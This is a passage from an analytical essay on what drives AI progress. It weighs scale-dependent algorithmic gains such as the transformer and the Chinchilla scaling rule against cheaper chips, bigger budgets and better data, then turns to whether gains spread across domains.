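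The new method can also be worse on small models. The two curves cross where C = (b/a)^(1/(β − α)), and below that point the old method performs better. A researcher who tried the new method only on small models would have good reason to drop it.

### Rebuilding the old designs

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT looked for methods whose benefit grows with computing power. To find which inventions lay behind the 22,000-fold gain that the 2024 formula implies, they rebuilt older designs and measured how much computing power each change saved.

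Researchers began with a small modern transformer of 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one modern feature at a time with its predecessor and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach a loss of 5.3.

| Newer choice | Older choice | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| SwiGLU, a cut-off function | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Rotary codes for word position | Sinusoidal codes | 1.44× |
| Newer schedules for the size of weight updates | Older schedules | under 1.05× |
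| Rescaling the numbers before each layer's main step | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a rule for updating weights | SGD, a simpler rule | under 2× |

Multiplying such gains overstates their combined effect. A transformer with four of the older choices should have needed about 3.5 times as much compute as the modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. When the comparison also included the move from the LSTM, the separate gains multiplied to 21.7, but the measured gain was 7.9. This is probably because the parts of a design suit one another, so an old part does more harm among new ones than it did in its original setting. Gundlach and colleagues compare it to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The rival view's first premise, that savings multiply, holds for successive records in the NanoGPT speedrun, because contestants time each one against the last, but it may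 not hold for gains measured separately.

Even with generous allowances from other studies for better data, better tokenizers and a newer design called mixture of experts, the total came to about 76-fold. That is nearly 300 times too small to explain the 2024 estimate.

Gundlach and colleagues then compared how whole designs improve with scale. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a fixed-size summary, while a transformer lets each token draw directly on all earlier ones. They trained transformers of 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, and tuned the learning rate (the size of the weight updates) separately for each design. Reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) for the modern transformer, C^(−0.089) for the older transformer and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM.

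The curves for the two transformers are nearly parallel, so the refinements between them reduce the compute needed by about the same factor at any scale. The LSTM's curve is much flatter. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the transformer's compute budget, so every tenfold increase in C makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger. The fitted transformer and LSTM curves cross near 10¹³ operations, a tiny amount by current standards.

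### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

The other large change was in how developers divide a fixed amount of computing power between a larger model and more training text, not in the model's design. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in computing power, C, for a larger model, with parameters growing as C^0.73 and data as C^0.27. In 2022 a team at DeepMind found that the two should grow at roughly the same rate, a recipe now named after the team's Chinchilla model.

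At 1.3 × 10²² operations, which Gundlach and colleagues take as the frontier of 2023, the Kaplan rule gives a model of about 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens of text. The Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. According to the DeepMind team's scaling law, the Kaplan model's loss is 0.53 above the floor, and 0.43 of that comes from training on too little text. The Chinchilla model's loss is 0.43 above the floor in total.

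The Kaplan rule skews the balance further as budgets grow, so the mistake wastes more computing power. The paper's formula puts the gain from correcting it at almost nothing for 10¹⁹ operations, 1.8-fold for 10²¹, 3.7-fold at the 2023 frontier and about sevenfold for 10²³. These figures are calculated, not measured in new training runs, but Ho and colleagues had found a similar two- to fourfold saving in 2024 at the frontier of the day.

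### The reconstructed total

To estimate the whole gain between 2012 and 2023, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to the 2023 frontier:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² operations |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer, with the Kaplan rule | 352× |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× |
| Everything else | 2.6× |
| Total, before rounding | 3,360× |

On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes make up 88% of the total, and the transformer alone makes up 72%. This total works out to an average improvement of 2.1 times a year. It falls short of the 2024 estimate by a factor of 6.5. Better data, errors in the exponents or inventions that the paper leaves out may explain the gap.

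Small models benefited much less. At 10¹⁶ operations, the same changes may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives in ten years. A company at the frontier gained a factor of thousands from the same published ideas that gave a hobbyist a factor of 20.

### The rate depends on the baseline

Suppose a company builds a larger mixture-of-experts transformer every year without changing its methods. Measured against LSTMs, its efficiency rises by about 63% a year, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Measured against ordinary transformers, it remains twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Both figures are correct, so researchers could keep measuring exponential progress against an old baseline even if nobody improved on current methods.

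Steven Byrnes gives a similar example in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose the transformer was *N* times as efficient as the LSTM at 2018's scale and 10*N* times as efficient at 2025's. Even with no other improvements in those seven years, a comparison with LSTMs would show an extra tenfold gain, or nearly 40% a year. Byrnes describes this as continuing to benefit from a one-time switch.

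The logarithmic accounting from the first section has the same weakness. If compute grows tenfold and the transformer stays the same, effective compute in LSTM terms grows 10 × 2.4 = 24 times. The method would attribute log 2.4/log 24, or about 28%, of that growth to algorithms, even though no algorithm had changed. A sceptic could fairly attribute that 28% to hardware instead. But the extra hardware would have achieved much less with LSTMs, so the growth depended on both the hardware and the transformer, and there is no single correct way to divide the credit.

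It is unclear how badly this distorts the 2024 estimate. One commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that the data include many transformers from different years. If later ones did no better than earlier ones of the same size, the statistical fit should in principle reflect that, but later models are also larger, which makes the effects of date and size hard to separate. Ho and colleagues tried formulas in which the exponents differed between designs or changed over time. These explained 88 to 91% of the variation in held-out data, against about 91% for the formula they chose, so the data could not show which formula was right. In their 2025 work on benchmarks, Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods raise the line relating capability to the logarithm of compute without changing its slope, and left the alternative for later research.

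### How much the extrapolation can bear

The largest LSTM in the MIT experiments used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the 3,360-fold figure depends on extending a trend line by about five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, whose estimate the paper tests, accepts much of the paper's argument in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* but calls this step "heroically extrapolating". He also points out that the degree to which an improvement's benefit depends on scale may itself change with scale.

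Small errors in the exponents can change the total gain greatly over such a large range of computing power. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in each direction. The total ranged from 485 to 35,860 when they held the measured loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, and from 17 to 2,160,000 when they did not. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is much more robust than the total.

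A flat LSTM curve could also reflect poor tuning. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers and very little time doing the same for LSTMs, and tuning has shrunk apparent gaps before. Many researchers thought SGD hopeless for transformers until others found that small batches and the right settings closed most of the gap. More recently, *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) tested a change to the Muon update rule and found that about nine-tenths of its apparent benefit vanished once the standard version was properly tuned. The remaining tenth grew with model size, but the paper tested only three sizes, all tiny.

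Other experiments support the direction of the LSTM result, though not its exact size. In *Scaling Laws for Acoustic Models* (2021), Droppo and Elibol trained LSTMs and transformers on speech. LSTMs did better at small sizes, but their loss fell as C^(−0.167), while the transformers' loss fell as C^(−0.197). These exponents imply that the transformer's advantage grows as C^0.18, about half the slope that Gundlach and colleagues found for text.

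Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, re-examined the translation experiments that introduced the transformer in 2017. The basic transformer took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ operations to match the best earlier system, which had taken 7.7 × 10¹⁹. From this and a second comparison, they estimated a 20- to 50-fold gain in efficiency. This shows a very large gain without extrapolation, though it isn't a direct check on the MIT curves because the earlier systems were not plain LSTMs. In their own tests on small models, changes they expected to help only at scale hurt performance at the smallest sizes but made little difference as the models grew.

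The poor slope seems to be a limitation of the original LSTM rather than of all networks that read text in order. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) trained 672 models to compare transformers with a modern descendant of the LSTM. The descendant reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget from about 3 × 10¹⁸ to 8 × 10²² operations. So the transformer may have been one of several designs able to make good use of large budgets.

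Some gains may shrink with scale instead. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) uses a scaling law to predict that Muon will fall behind AdamW once models reach 7 billion parameters. The prediction is weak because the predicted difference in loss is about 0.002, which is less than the fitted formulas' typical error. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports the opposite.

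### Mixture of experts, data and later training

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The model can therefore store a great deal while doing little arithmetic per token. The paper's treatment of these models is thin, because Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on them and used a flat factor of two from earlier studies.

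Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models to measure how many times more compute an ordinary model needs than a mixture-of-experts model to reach the same loss. They found that this factor rises with compute, and predicted that it would exceed seven at 10²² operations for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, 0.85 billion of them active for any token, and an ordinary model with 6.1 billion, both on the same trillion tokens. Their final losses were within 0.01 of each other, although the ordinary model needed more than seven times as much compute.

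Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites another study that implies a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ operations. But *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) suggests that in some conditions extra experts mainly change the constants in the scaling law, not the exponents. Still, if sevenfold is right for the 2023 frontier, the reconstructed total rises from 3,360 to nearly 12,000, much closer to the 2024 estimate, and the scale-dependent share of the logarithmic gain rises from 88% to about 97%. Correcting this weakness would therefore strengthen the paper's main conclusion.

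The lack of data experiments is more damaging. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models with each year's public recipe on each year's public data. At 10¹⁹ operations, they attribute a 12-fold compute saving between 2019 and 2025 to better data and only a 3.7-fold saving to better recipes. They scored their models on simple benchmarks instead of loss, and warn that the models were too small to show gains that appear only at scale. They also argue that much of the work on recipes shouldn't be judged by efficiency, because its main contribution was to stop large training runs from breaking down. Such improvements make large models possible without reducing the compute needed to train small ones.

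The MIT reconstruction also does not cover the reinforcement learning stage. This stage probably depends on scale too, because a model must sometimes succeed before rewards can reinforce success, and Forethought cites evidence that small models stop improving much earlier than large ones. But nobody has yet measured how the gain changes with compute. Anson Ho noted in early 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. An old invention becoming more useful as compute grows cannot explain that improvement, and he thinks better data is the more likely cause.

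### Byrnes's reading

Byrnes draws the boldest conclusion from these results, attributing a huge gain to the transformer with well-chosen settings in the February 2026 revision of the essay. Byrnes estimates that all other improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018 together give "probably <10×", or about 30% a year. Within that total, mixture of experts accounts for a two- or threefold gain, the refinements that Gundlach and colleagues tested for less than 1.5-fold, and inventions they did not test for perhaps another twofold.

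Byrnes puts the rest of what people call algorithmic progress into other categories. Engineers constantly adapt software to new chips, but the gains are limited because nobody can use more than 100% of a chip. These gains are also easy to count twice. Suppose a company buys more chips, problems in connecting them cut the usable share of their power from 60% to 40%, and its engineers then bring the share back to 60%. If the company reports a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain and also counts the new chips at full strength, it counts the same improvement twice. Better data and methods for handling long documents are separate categories, and Byrnes does not try to quantify the gain from the long-document methods. Reasoning and reinforcement learning are important too, but Byrnes doubts that "efficiency" describes what they add.

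As a check, Byrnes splits the 600-fold fall in the cost of matching GPT-2 into factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for learning algorithms, 2.5 for software optimisation and 8 for data. These multiply to 600, but Byrnes chose them to fit, so the match shows only that the account is possible.

The tenfold figure is a rough judgement by someone who admits to having no experience training language models, and it may be too low. The speedrun's gain of about 30-fold since 2019 is three times as large. One commenter listed more than a dozen techniques from DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and similar models that the MIT team had not tested. A member of that team replied that the paper's coverage ends in mid-2023 and that several of the later techniques were important. But Patel and Han found only a 3.7-fold gain from recipes. Together, these results put the gain from recipes since 2019 between 4- and 30-fold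 for small models, or a factor of about 1.2 to 1.6 a year.

### Small steps, large steps and the need for compute

The sceptics' first premise holds for most improvements but not for a few of the most important. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction saved far more computing power than the typical refinement, but only because companies later spent much more on training. The transformer may have brought a 352-fold gain by 2023, but nobody could have achieved that gain in 2017. This also partly supports the second premise, because some of the growth usually attributed to algorithms came from hardware.

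If training budgets stopped growing, the savings from existing methods would level off. Progress would then depend on better data, on small refinements, which add up more slowly, and on new ideas that help at the current scale. Such ideas could also be harder to find, because a small test may not show which ones will help in a large run. Forethought points out that such ideas become easier to spot while budgets grow. If the transformer were still unknown in 2026, even a badly built one would beat an LSTM so clearly at today's scale that researchers could hardly miss it. These effects matter for any forecast in which AI systems look for better algorithms on a fixed supply of chips.

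## What hardware, networks and data contributed

According to the sceptical argument, progress in AI looks exponential because of hardware, networks and data. Training compute, at least, has grown exponentially, and faster since deep learning took off. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) lists how many operations it took to train each of 123 milestone systems, the oldest from 1952. The number doubled about every 20 months before 2010, roughly in line with Moore's law, and about every six months afterwards. Over ten years, the slower rate multiplies compute by 64 and the faster one by about a million.

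The early trend comes from only 19 systems, and its doubling time could be from 17 to 29 months. The later trend comes from 72 systems of ordinary size for their time, and its doubling time could be from four to nine months. Starting with AlphaGo in late 2015, large companies also trained systems with 10 to 100 times as much compute as others of the period. Compute for these larger systems doubled more slowly, about every ten months. But Sevilla and colleagues had just 16 examples, chose them partly by intuition and thought the slowdown might be noise.

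Estimates of how fast training compute grew differ widely over short periods. Earlier researchers had found that it doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018, but took more than two years to double between 2018 and 2020. The largest training run of 2020, for GPT-3, used only 1.5 times as much compute as the largest of 2017, for AlphaGo Zero. In early 2022 Lohn and Musser extended the 3.4-month trend and concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties made it unsustainable. They added that a slowdown might already have begun.

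Compute has continued to grow faster than Moore's law. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a set of charts last updated in November 2026, compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020 (90% interval: four- to sixfold), doubling every 5.2 months.

### Cheaper chips and bigger budgets

A company can train with more compute because each dollar buys more arithmetic or because it spends more dollars. Since 2023, the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year, after inflation. If compute grows fivefold a year, bigger budgets must supply the remaining factor of 5/1.49, or about 3.4. Epoch AI also reports that training costs have grown 3.5-fold a year, which fits well. On the logarithmic accounting from the first section, cheaper chips therefore explain

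log 1.49 / log 5 = 0.173/0.699 ≈ 25%

of the growth in training compute, and bigger budgets explain the other 75%.

Part of the extra money paid for keeping the chips busy longer. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, which allows a finer division:

| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| More performance per dollar | 1.49 | 25% |
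| Longer training runs | 1.4 | 21% |
| More money in chips at any one time | 2.4 | 54% |
| All training compute | 5 | 100% |

The 2.4 is what remains after accounting for the other two factors. Epoch AI attributes a bigger share, about a third of the growth, to longer training runs, but it counts from 2018. This source of growth may soon end, because runs longer than about nine months stop making economic sense and frontier runs are on course to reach that length around 2027.

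These shares depend on several assumptions. The calculation applies the chip trend since 2023 to a compute trend that began in 2020. It also assumes that the leading companies pay average prices, although some get discounts or design their own chips, and that they use the same fraction of their chips' computing power every year. The shares also vary a lot over short periods, because performance per dollar barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

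Comparing two rented devices gives a slightly larger share. Gundlach notes that Google's TPU v3 delivered 420 trillion operations a second for $8 an hour in 2019, while Nvidia's H100 delivered 1,979 trillion for about $3.44 in 2024. Operations per dollar therefore rose elevenfold in five years, or 1.6 times a year, which puts the chips' share at 30%. If compute grew only fourfold a year, the low end of Epoch AI's range, the share would be about a third. However, the H100 figure is a peak that usually assumes a shortcut for skipping zeros, which training runs rarely use. Without it, the chip is half as fast, the gain falls to 1.4 times a year, and the share falls to 21%. On these figures, cheaper chips account for between a fifth and about a third of the growth in training compute.

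Most of what sceptics attribute to hardware is therefore due to spending, but the two are linked. Better chips increased the amount of arithmetic a dollar buys by 49% a year, or about elevenfold over six years. Without those chips, a training run in 2026 would have cost eleven times as much, and investors might well have refused to pay for it.

Leading companies have also taken a growing share of the world's chips. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, much more slowly than the long-run growth in computing power used for the largest training runs. Rapid growth in revenue and funding let OpenAI and Anthropic expand their computing power faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI, but they cannot outgrow the total supply forever.

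Cheaper chips matter more to someone who keeps repeating the same task. In 2024 Karpathy reproduced the largest version of GPT-2 for $672. Gundlach puts the original cost at up to $50,000, about 74 times as much, and attributes a factor of about 10 to cheaper hardware, 3 to needing fewer operations, and the remaining factor of a little over 2 to software that keeps the chips busier. Hardware therefore accounts for more than half of the drop on a logarithmic scale. Gundlach warns that the price and training estimates could easily be off by a factor of four.

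To find hardware's share of progress as a whole, software progress has to go into the same account. The next table combines fivefold growth in compute with four of the yearly rates that researchers have proposed for software:

| Software gain per year | Cheaper chips | Bigger budgets | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6× (small language models, same data) | 19% | 58% | 23% |
| 2.7× (loss of language models) | 15% | 47% | 38% |
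| 6× (combined benchmark score) | 12% | 36% | 53% |
| 10× (Anson Ho's best guess) | 10% | 31% | 59% |

Computing power as a whole produced most of the growth on the two lower estimates and a little under half on the two higher ones. Cheaper chips accounted for less than a fifth on all four. Witbrock's impression in 2017 was that processing power contributed two-thirds and data and algorithms together 30%, which falls within this range. The division between compute and software is partly artificial, because methods such as the transformer save more as compute grows.

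### Links between chips and text from the web

Developers who buy thousands of chips also need fast links between them to use them all in one training run. An H100 does at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a run of 10²⁶ operations would take a single chip more than 3,000 years. Twenty thousand H100s, each working at 40% of top speed, would finish in about five months, provided they can all work on the same model.

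The simplest way to train a model on many chips is to give each chip a copy of the model and a different batch of text. Each chip calculates how its batch would change the weights, and the chips average their results before the next step. This fails when the model is too big for one chip. A trillion weights at two bytes each fill two terabytes, the memory of 25 H100s, and training has to store more than the weights. Engineers then split the layers, and often the arithmetic inside each layer, among many chips, which exchange intermediate results throughout every step. If the links between them are slow, the chips spend much of their time waiting.

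Without such links, the same money would have bought thousands of small models instead of one large one. A large run needs both the chips and the links, so it is impossible to give the links a percentage of their own. Gundlach makes a similar point about software for spreading work across chips. It saves little money on a model that people can already train, and it mostly helps by making larger models practical. The need to move data still limits how large a language model can be.

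The internet contributed text, which developers could not have gathered so cheaply in such quantity anywhere else. OpenWebText, a public collection modelled on the one used to train GPT-2, has about 9 billion tokens from pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and upvoted, so those users had in effect done a first round of quality control for free. Patel and Han speak of hundreds of trillions of tokens for today's large models, more than 10,000 times as much.

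The growth in compute already includes this growth in the amount of text, because each additional token requires additional arithmetic. Counting the extra text as a separate contribution from data, on top of all the compute, would count the same input twice. The compute figures do not include how much a model learns from each token, which depends on the quality of the text.

### Better data and better recipes

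Patel and Han paired old training recipes with new text collections, and new recipes with old collections, to separate the effects of methods and data. A recipe covers the architecture, the rule for updating the weights, their starting values and the training schedule. The recipes range from GPT-2's to that of OLMo 2, an open model, and the collections range from OpenWebText to UltraFineWeb. UltraFineWeb's makers trained a classifier to select, from scrapes of the whole web, the text most likely to improve a model.

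Patel and Han measured performance on ten fairly easy benchmarks, most of them multiple-choice. Loss would have been a poor measure here, because a model does well on a held-out text if its training data happened to resemble that text. They repeated training runs from different random starting points to reduce noise.

At 10¹⁹ operations, the largest budget they tried, the 12.0-fold saving from better data and the 3.7-fold saving from better recipes multiply to about 44-fold between 2019 and 2025, or 1.9-fold a year. Data account for

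log 12.0 / log 44.4 = 1.079/1.647 ≈ 66%

of this, and recipes for 34%. "Mostly data" is a fair description, but a two-to-one division is less lopsided than 12.0 against 3.7 may sound.

Multiplying the factors is reasonable because the gains hardly depended on each other. Patel and Han fitted a formula that adds one amount to the score for the recipe and another for the data, which explained 88% of the variation. A better dataset helped old recipes about as much as new ones. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that the separate gains from parts of an architecture multiplied to much more than the gain from using those parts together.

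The experiment's main weakness is its scale, since 10¹⁹ operations are a ten-millionth of 10²⁶. Patel and Han suspect that their data improvements would matter less for large models. A small model can store little, so poor text takes up room it needs for something useful, while a large model has room for a good deal of poor text. Strict filtering may even harm a large model, because the little text that remains has to be repeated dozens of times, which works worse than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Frontier developers need especially large amounts of text, because they train models on up to 100 times as much as the Chinchilla rule recommends for a model's size in order to get a smaller model that is cheaper to run.

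The experiment probably also understates the value of the recipes that keep large training runs from breaking down. As models grow, the updates to their weights can explode or shrink to nothing, memory can run out, and training can become impractically slow. One remedy Patel and Han mention is FlashAttention, which organises a transformer's calculations so that less data moves between a chip's memory and its processors. A test at 10¹⁹ operations shows little of the benefit of such work, because a run that small was never likely to break down. Some of the growth in compute therefore depended on better recipes as well as faster links.

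### Whether data progress is a kind of algorithmic progress

Some people who train models think that most of what is called algorithmic progress is progress in data. Forecasters often estimate how much progress compute explains and call the rest "algorithmic", although the core designs have changed little. Meta's Llama 2 (2023) and Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) have very similar architectures, but Qwen3 does far better on tests. Its developers trained it on much more mathematics, code and other material close to what the tests measure.

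That comparison is suggestive, but it changes several things at once. Qwen3 was trained on about 36 trillion tokens and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, so for models of equal size, Qwen3 took about eighteen times as much compute. Qwen3's developers also trained it with reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. Patel and Han avoided this problem by changing the data and the recipe separately, though only for small models.

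Gundlach rejects the view that most progress is data progress, arguing instead that "it is not the data, but how you use it". The evidence comes from attempts to reproduce GPT-2. The original models appear to have trained on about 100 billion tokens. With FineWeb-Edu, a newer collection of educational web pages, Karpathy needed fewer than 30 billion to match the largest version on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage. Matching the smallest version took fewer than 10 billion. Better text appears to have reduced the tokens needed by a factor of three or four for the largest version and ten for the smallest.

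But OpenAI's collection held only about 10 billion tokens, so OpenAI must have trained GPT-2 on the same pages about ten times, while Karpathy generally trained his models on fresh text. (OpenAI did not report the number of passes, and outside estimates go as high as 100.) If OpenAI had gathered more text, avoided the repetition and known the best amount to use, it might have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently with text of the same quality. Gundlach guesses that better text alone, with the size of the collection fixed, would give a two- to fourfold gain.

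Repetition of training text is unlikely to explain Patel and Han's twelvefold gain. By the common rule of about twenty tokens per parameter, 10¹⁹ operations are enough to train a model of 290 million parameters on about 6 billion tokens, fewer than OpenWebText contains. If they kept close to that ratio, even their 2019-style models could be trained with little repetition, and most of the gain must have come from the content of the text.

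These gains may be narrower than they look. Gundlach points out that FineWeb-Edu may resemble HellaSwag more closely without being better text in general. The same doubt applies to Patel and Han's benchmarks, which include HellaSwag. Gundlach is more sympathetic to the view that data produced most of the progress on specialised tests such as FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. The saving could therefore be twelvefold on exam-style questions but much smaller on other tasks.

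Whether better data arrived from outside or came from research matters to the sceptical argument. Much of the web material used in the newer collections already existed in 2019, but researchers have since learned to extract clean text from pages, remove duplicates and predict which pages will help. These are methods, although they produce datasets, and researchers find them much as they find better architectures, by training small models and comparing the results. Ryan Greenblatt, whom Patel and Han cite, thinks automated researchers could do much of this work. The twelvefold gain is thus poor evidence that progress came from a growing supply of data, because a good part of the gain came from researchers making better use of data that already existed.

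### How long the data can last

The supply of training text may still run short. Under the Chinchilla rule, the optimal amount of text grows roughly with the square root of compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, developers need about 2.2 times as much text each year, or 56 times as much after five years. The web is growing far more slowly than that, and Patel and Han observe that there is a limit to how much curation can get out of a fixed collection.

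Developers can train on lower-quality web pages, reuse good ones, or have models produce new material, called synthetic data. Producing synthetic data can be as simple as having a model rewrite web pages more clearly. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, cannot by itself take the leading developer beyond what its best model has already learned.

Problems with checkable answers offer a way past that limit. A model can attempt a mathematics problem or a coding task many times, a program can reject the failures, and the model can then learn from solutions that are better than its typical attempt. AlphaGo Zero learned Go similarly, by playing against itself, with the rules determining the winner. Few questions in law or history have answers that a program can check as easily, so success in mathematics and code is a poor guide to how far synthetic data can replace human writing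 elsewhere.

Patel and Han did not test whether synthetic data can enlarge a training dataset without making models worse. They expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall if synthetic data can do this only slightly, though they have no particular reason to think that will happen. Because generating synthetic data takes computing power, a shortage of text becomes partly a need for more chips, which makes it harder to separate the contributions of data and hardware.

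### Frontier models with smaller training runs

Figures Anthropic released in December 2026 are hard to reconcile with the idea that ever larger training runs drive progress. Radar Digital reports that most Claude models released that year, including some that set benchmark records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the 2025 model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶. Fivefold growth in a year would bring that to 2.5 × 10²⁷, 25 times the level that most of the Claude models stayed below.

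Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress so fast that it has dominated recent growth in capabilities. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on the article, adds that Kaplan thinks a developer may be able to stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ operations in a single training run, as AI makes research more productive.

The figures also cast some doubt on the fivefold trend. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Most large laboratories keep these numbers secret for competitive reasons, so charts of frontier training compute rely partly on estimates. If the estimates for other companies are also too high, training compute has grown more slowly in recent years than the charts suggest, and software has contributed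 more to progress.

McCandlish's statement covers most of the year's Claude models, but not necessarily the largest. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov points out that Mythos and Fable, Anthropic's biggest models, could therefore have used more compute than the stated limit. Nesov also guesses that one of the smaller models may have learned partly from a bigger one, in which case the smaller model's total would omit some of the compute its abilities depended on. The limit does include reinforcement learning, according to a clarification from McCandlish that backslashN cites.

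"Algorithmic" is also ambiguous. In 机器之心's account, Kaplan contrasts algorithms with computing power and does not give data a separate share, and IT之家 reports McCandlish's contrast in the same terms. If the word covers everything except compute, as it often does in forecasts, Kaplan is describing software progress and may agree entirely with Patel and Han. If it excludes data, his account conflicts with theirs. However, Patel and Han studied only small pretraining runs with public data up to 2025, while Kaplan is writing about commercial models with both stages of training.

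Reinforcement learning shows how hard it is to separate the contribution of data from that of algorithms. GPT-4.5 had a lower pretraining loss than OpenAI's reasoning model o3, 0.876 against 0.902, but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, while o3 scored 149. Kaplan uses this comparison to show how much reinforcement learning can add. The technique is an algorithm, but it needs tasks on which a model can practise and earn rewards. Anthropic runs thousands of these training environments. Building them resembles collecting data more than inventing a learning rule, but a forecaster who measured only compute would count the whole benefit of reinforcement learning as algorithmic.

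Cotra and Denain report that OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. Better text, better methods and larger runs can all lower the loss, so the loss curve alone cannot show which of them caused the faster decline.

Even Kaplan calls compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume so much of it. A small final training run may follow a very large number of trial runs. Tadepalli uses a model, which Greenblatt proposed, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

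(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If the speed of software progress scales with experiment compute to the power of 0.45, ten times as much compute with the same researchers would make progress about 2.8 times as fast, and half as much would make it 27% slower. The exponent is an assumption, but if it is roughly right, a shortage of chips would slow the search for better methods even at a company whose final training runs had stopped growing.

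## Whether progress stays within domains

A sceptic can accept that algorithms improve quickly and still doubt that AI in general will get better, because the gains may stay in the fields where researchers made them. People who call AI progress "domain-bounded" may be making any of three claims:

1. A technique works in only one domain.
2. A trained system works in only one domain.
3. Improvement in one domain brings no improvement in others.

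A forecast depends on whether techniques, trained systems, or both carry over between fields. If techniques did not carry over, researchers would have to invent new ones for each field. If techniques carry over but trained systems do not, researchers must still gather data and train a new network for each field. Even a single system that handles every field might be the product of many separate efforts, with work on one field contributing nothing to the others.

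### Board games, proteins and a robot

DeepMind's AlphaZero (2017) learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by playing against itself. Its neural network estimates who will win from a given position and suggests moves, and a search procedure explores what might follow from them. Training shifts the suggestions towards the moves that came out best in the search, and the estimates towards the actual results of the games. DeepMind changed little between games besides the rules and the encoding of boards and moves, and AlphaZero beat a champion program in all three.

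AlphaZero used the same technique to learn chess, shogi and Go, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, starting from random weights. The millions of games it played in chess therefore did not improve its Go, and the chess network could not take a Go board as input. A sceptic might add that the three games are close to being one domain anyway, because they all have fixed rules, no hidden information and a clear result.

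Algorithmic improvements to the transformer can spread beyond the domain in which they were invented. Researchers designed the transformer to translate text, where each token stands for a word or part of one. To apply it to pictures, they cut each picture into small squares and treat each square as a token. In protein models, each token is an amino acid. The layers do much the same arithmetic in every case, so an improvement to the arithmetic can help in all these fields. FlashAttention, for instance, speeds up a transformer whatever its tokens stand for. But a protein model and a chatbot have separate weights, so training one further doesn't change the other.

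General language models use one set of weights for many tasks, including some that have little to do with language. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had several of them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, which is far from reliable, and controlling a robot is easier in a simulator than in a factory. But the same model also writes code and answers chemistry questions, so Brooks's 2017 view that every new problem needs its own learning structure no longer holds in general.

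The robot test does not show where Astra's skill came from. OpenAI may have trained Astra on robot simulations, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data to check. If it did, Astra can steer a robot because OpenAI trained it to, and its progress in mathematics or coding may have contributed nothing. To show that improvement spreads between domains, researchers would need to take two versions of a model, one with extra training in another field, and compare them on a skill that neither had practised.

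### What a single score assumes

Most of the evidence on whether improvement spreads is less direct and comes from benchmarks. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* compares how 17 benchmarks rank models. A rank correlation of 1 means that two benchmarks rank the models in the same order, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories, so a model's rank on one benchmark predicts its rank on another nearly as well when the two are in different categories.

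This agreement is the reason for the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks. The method gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a:

expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

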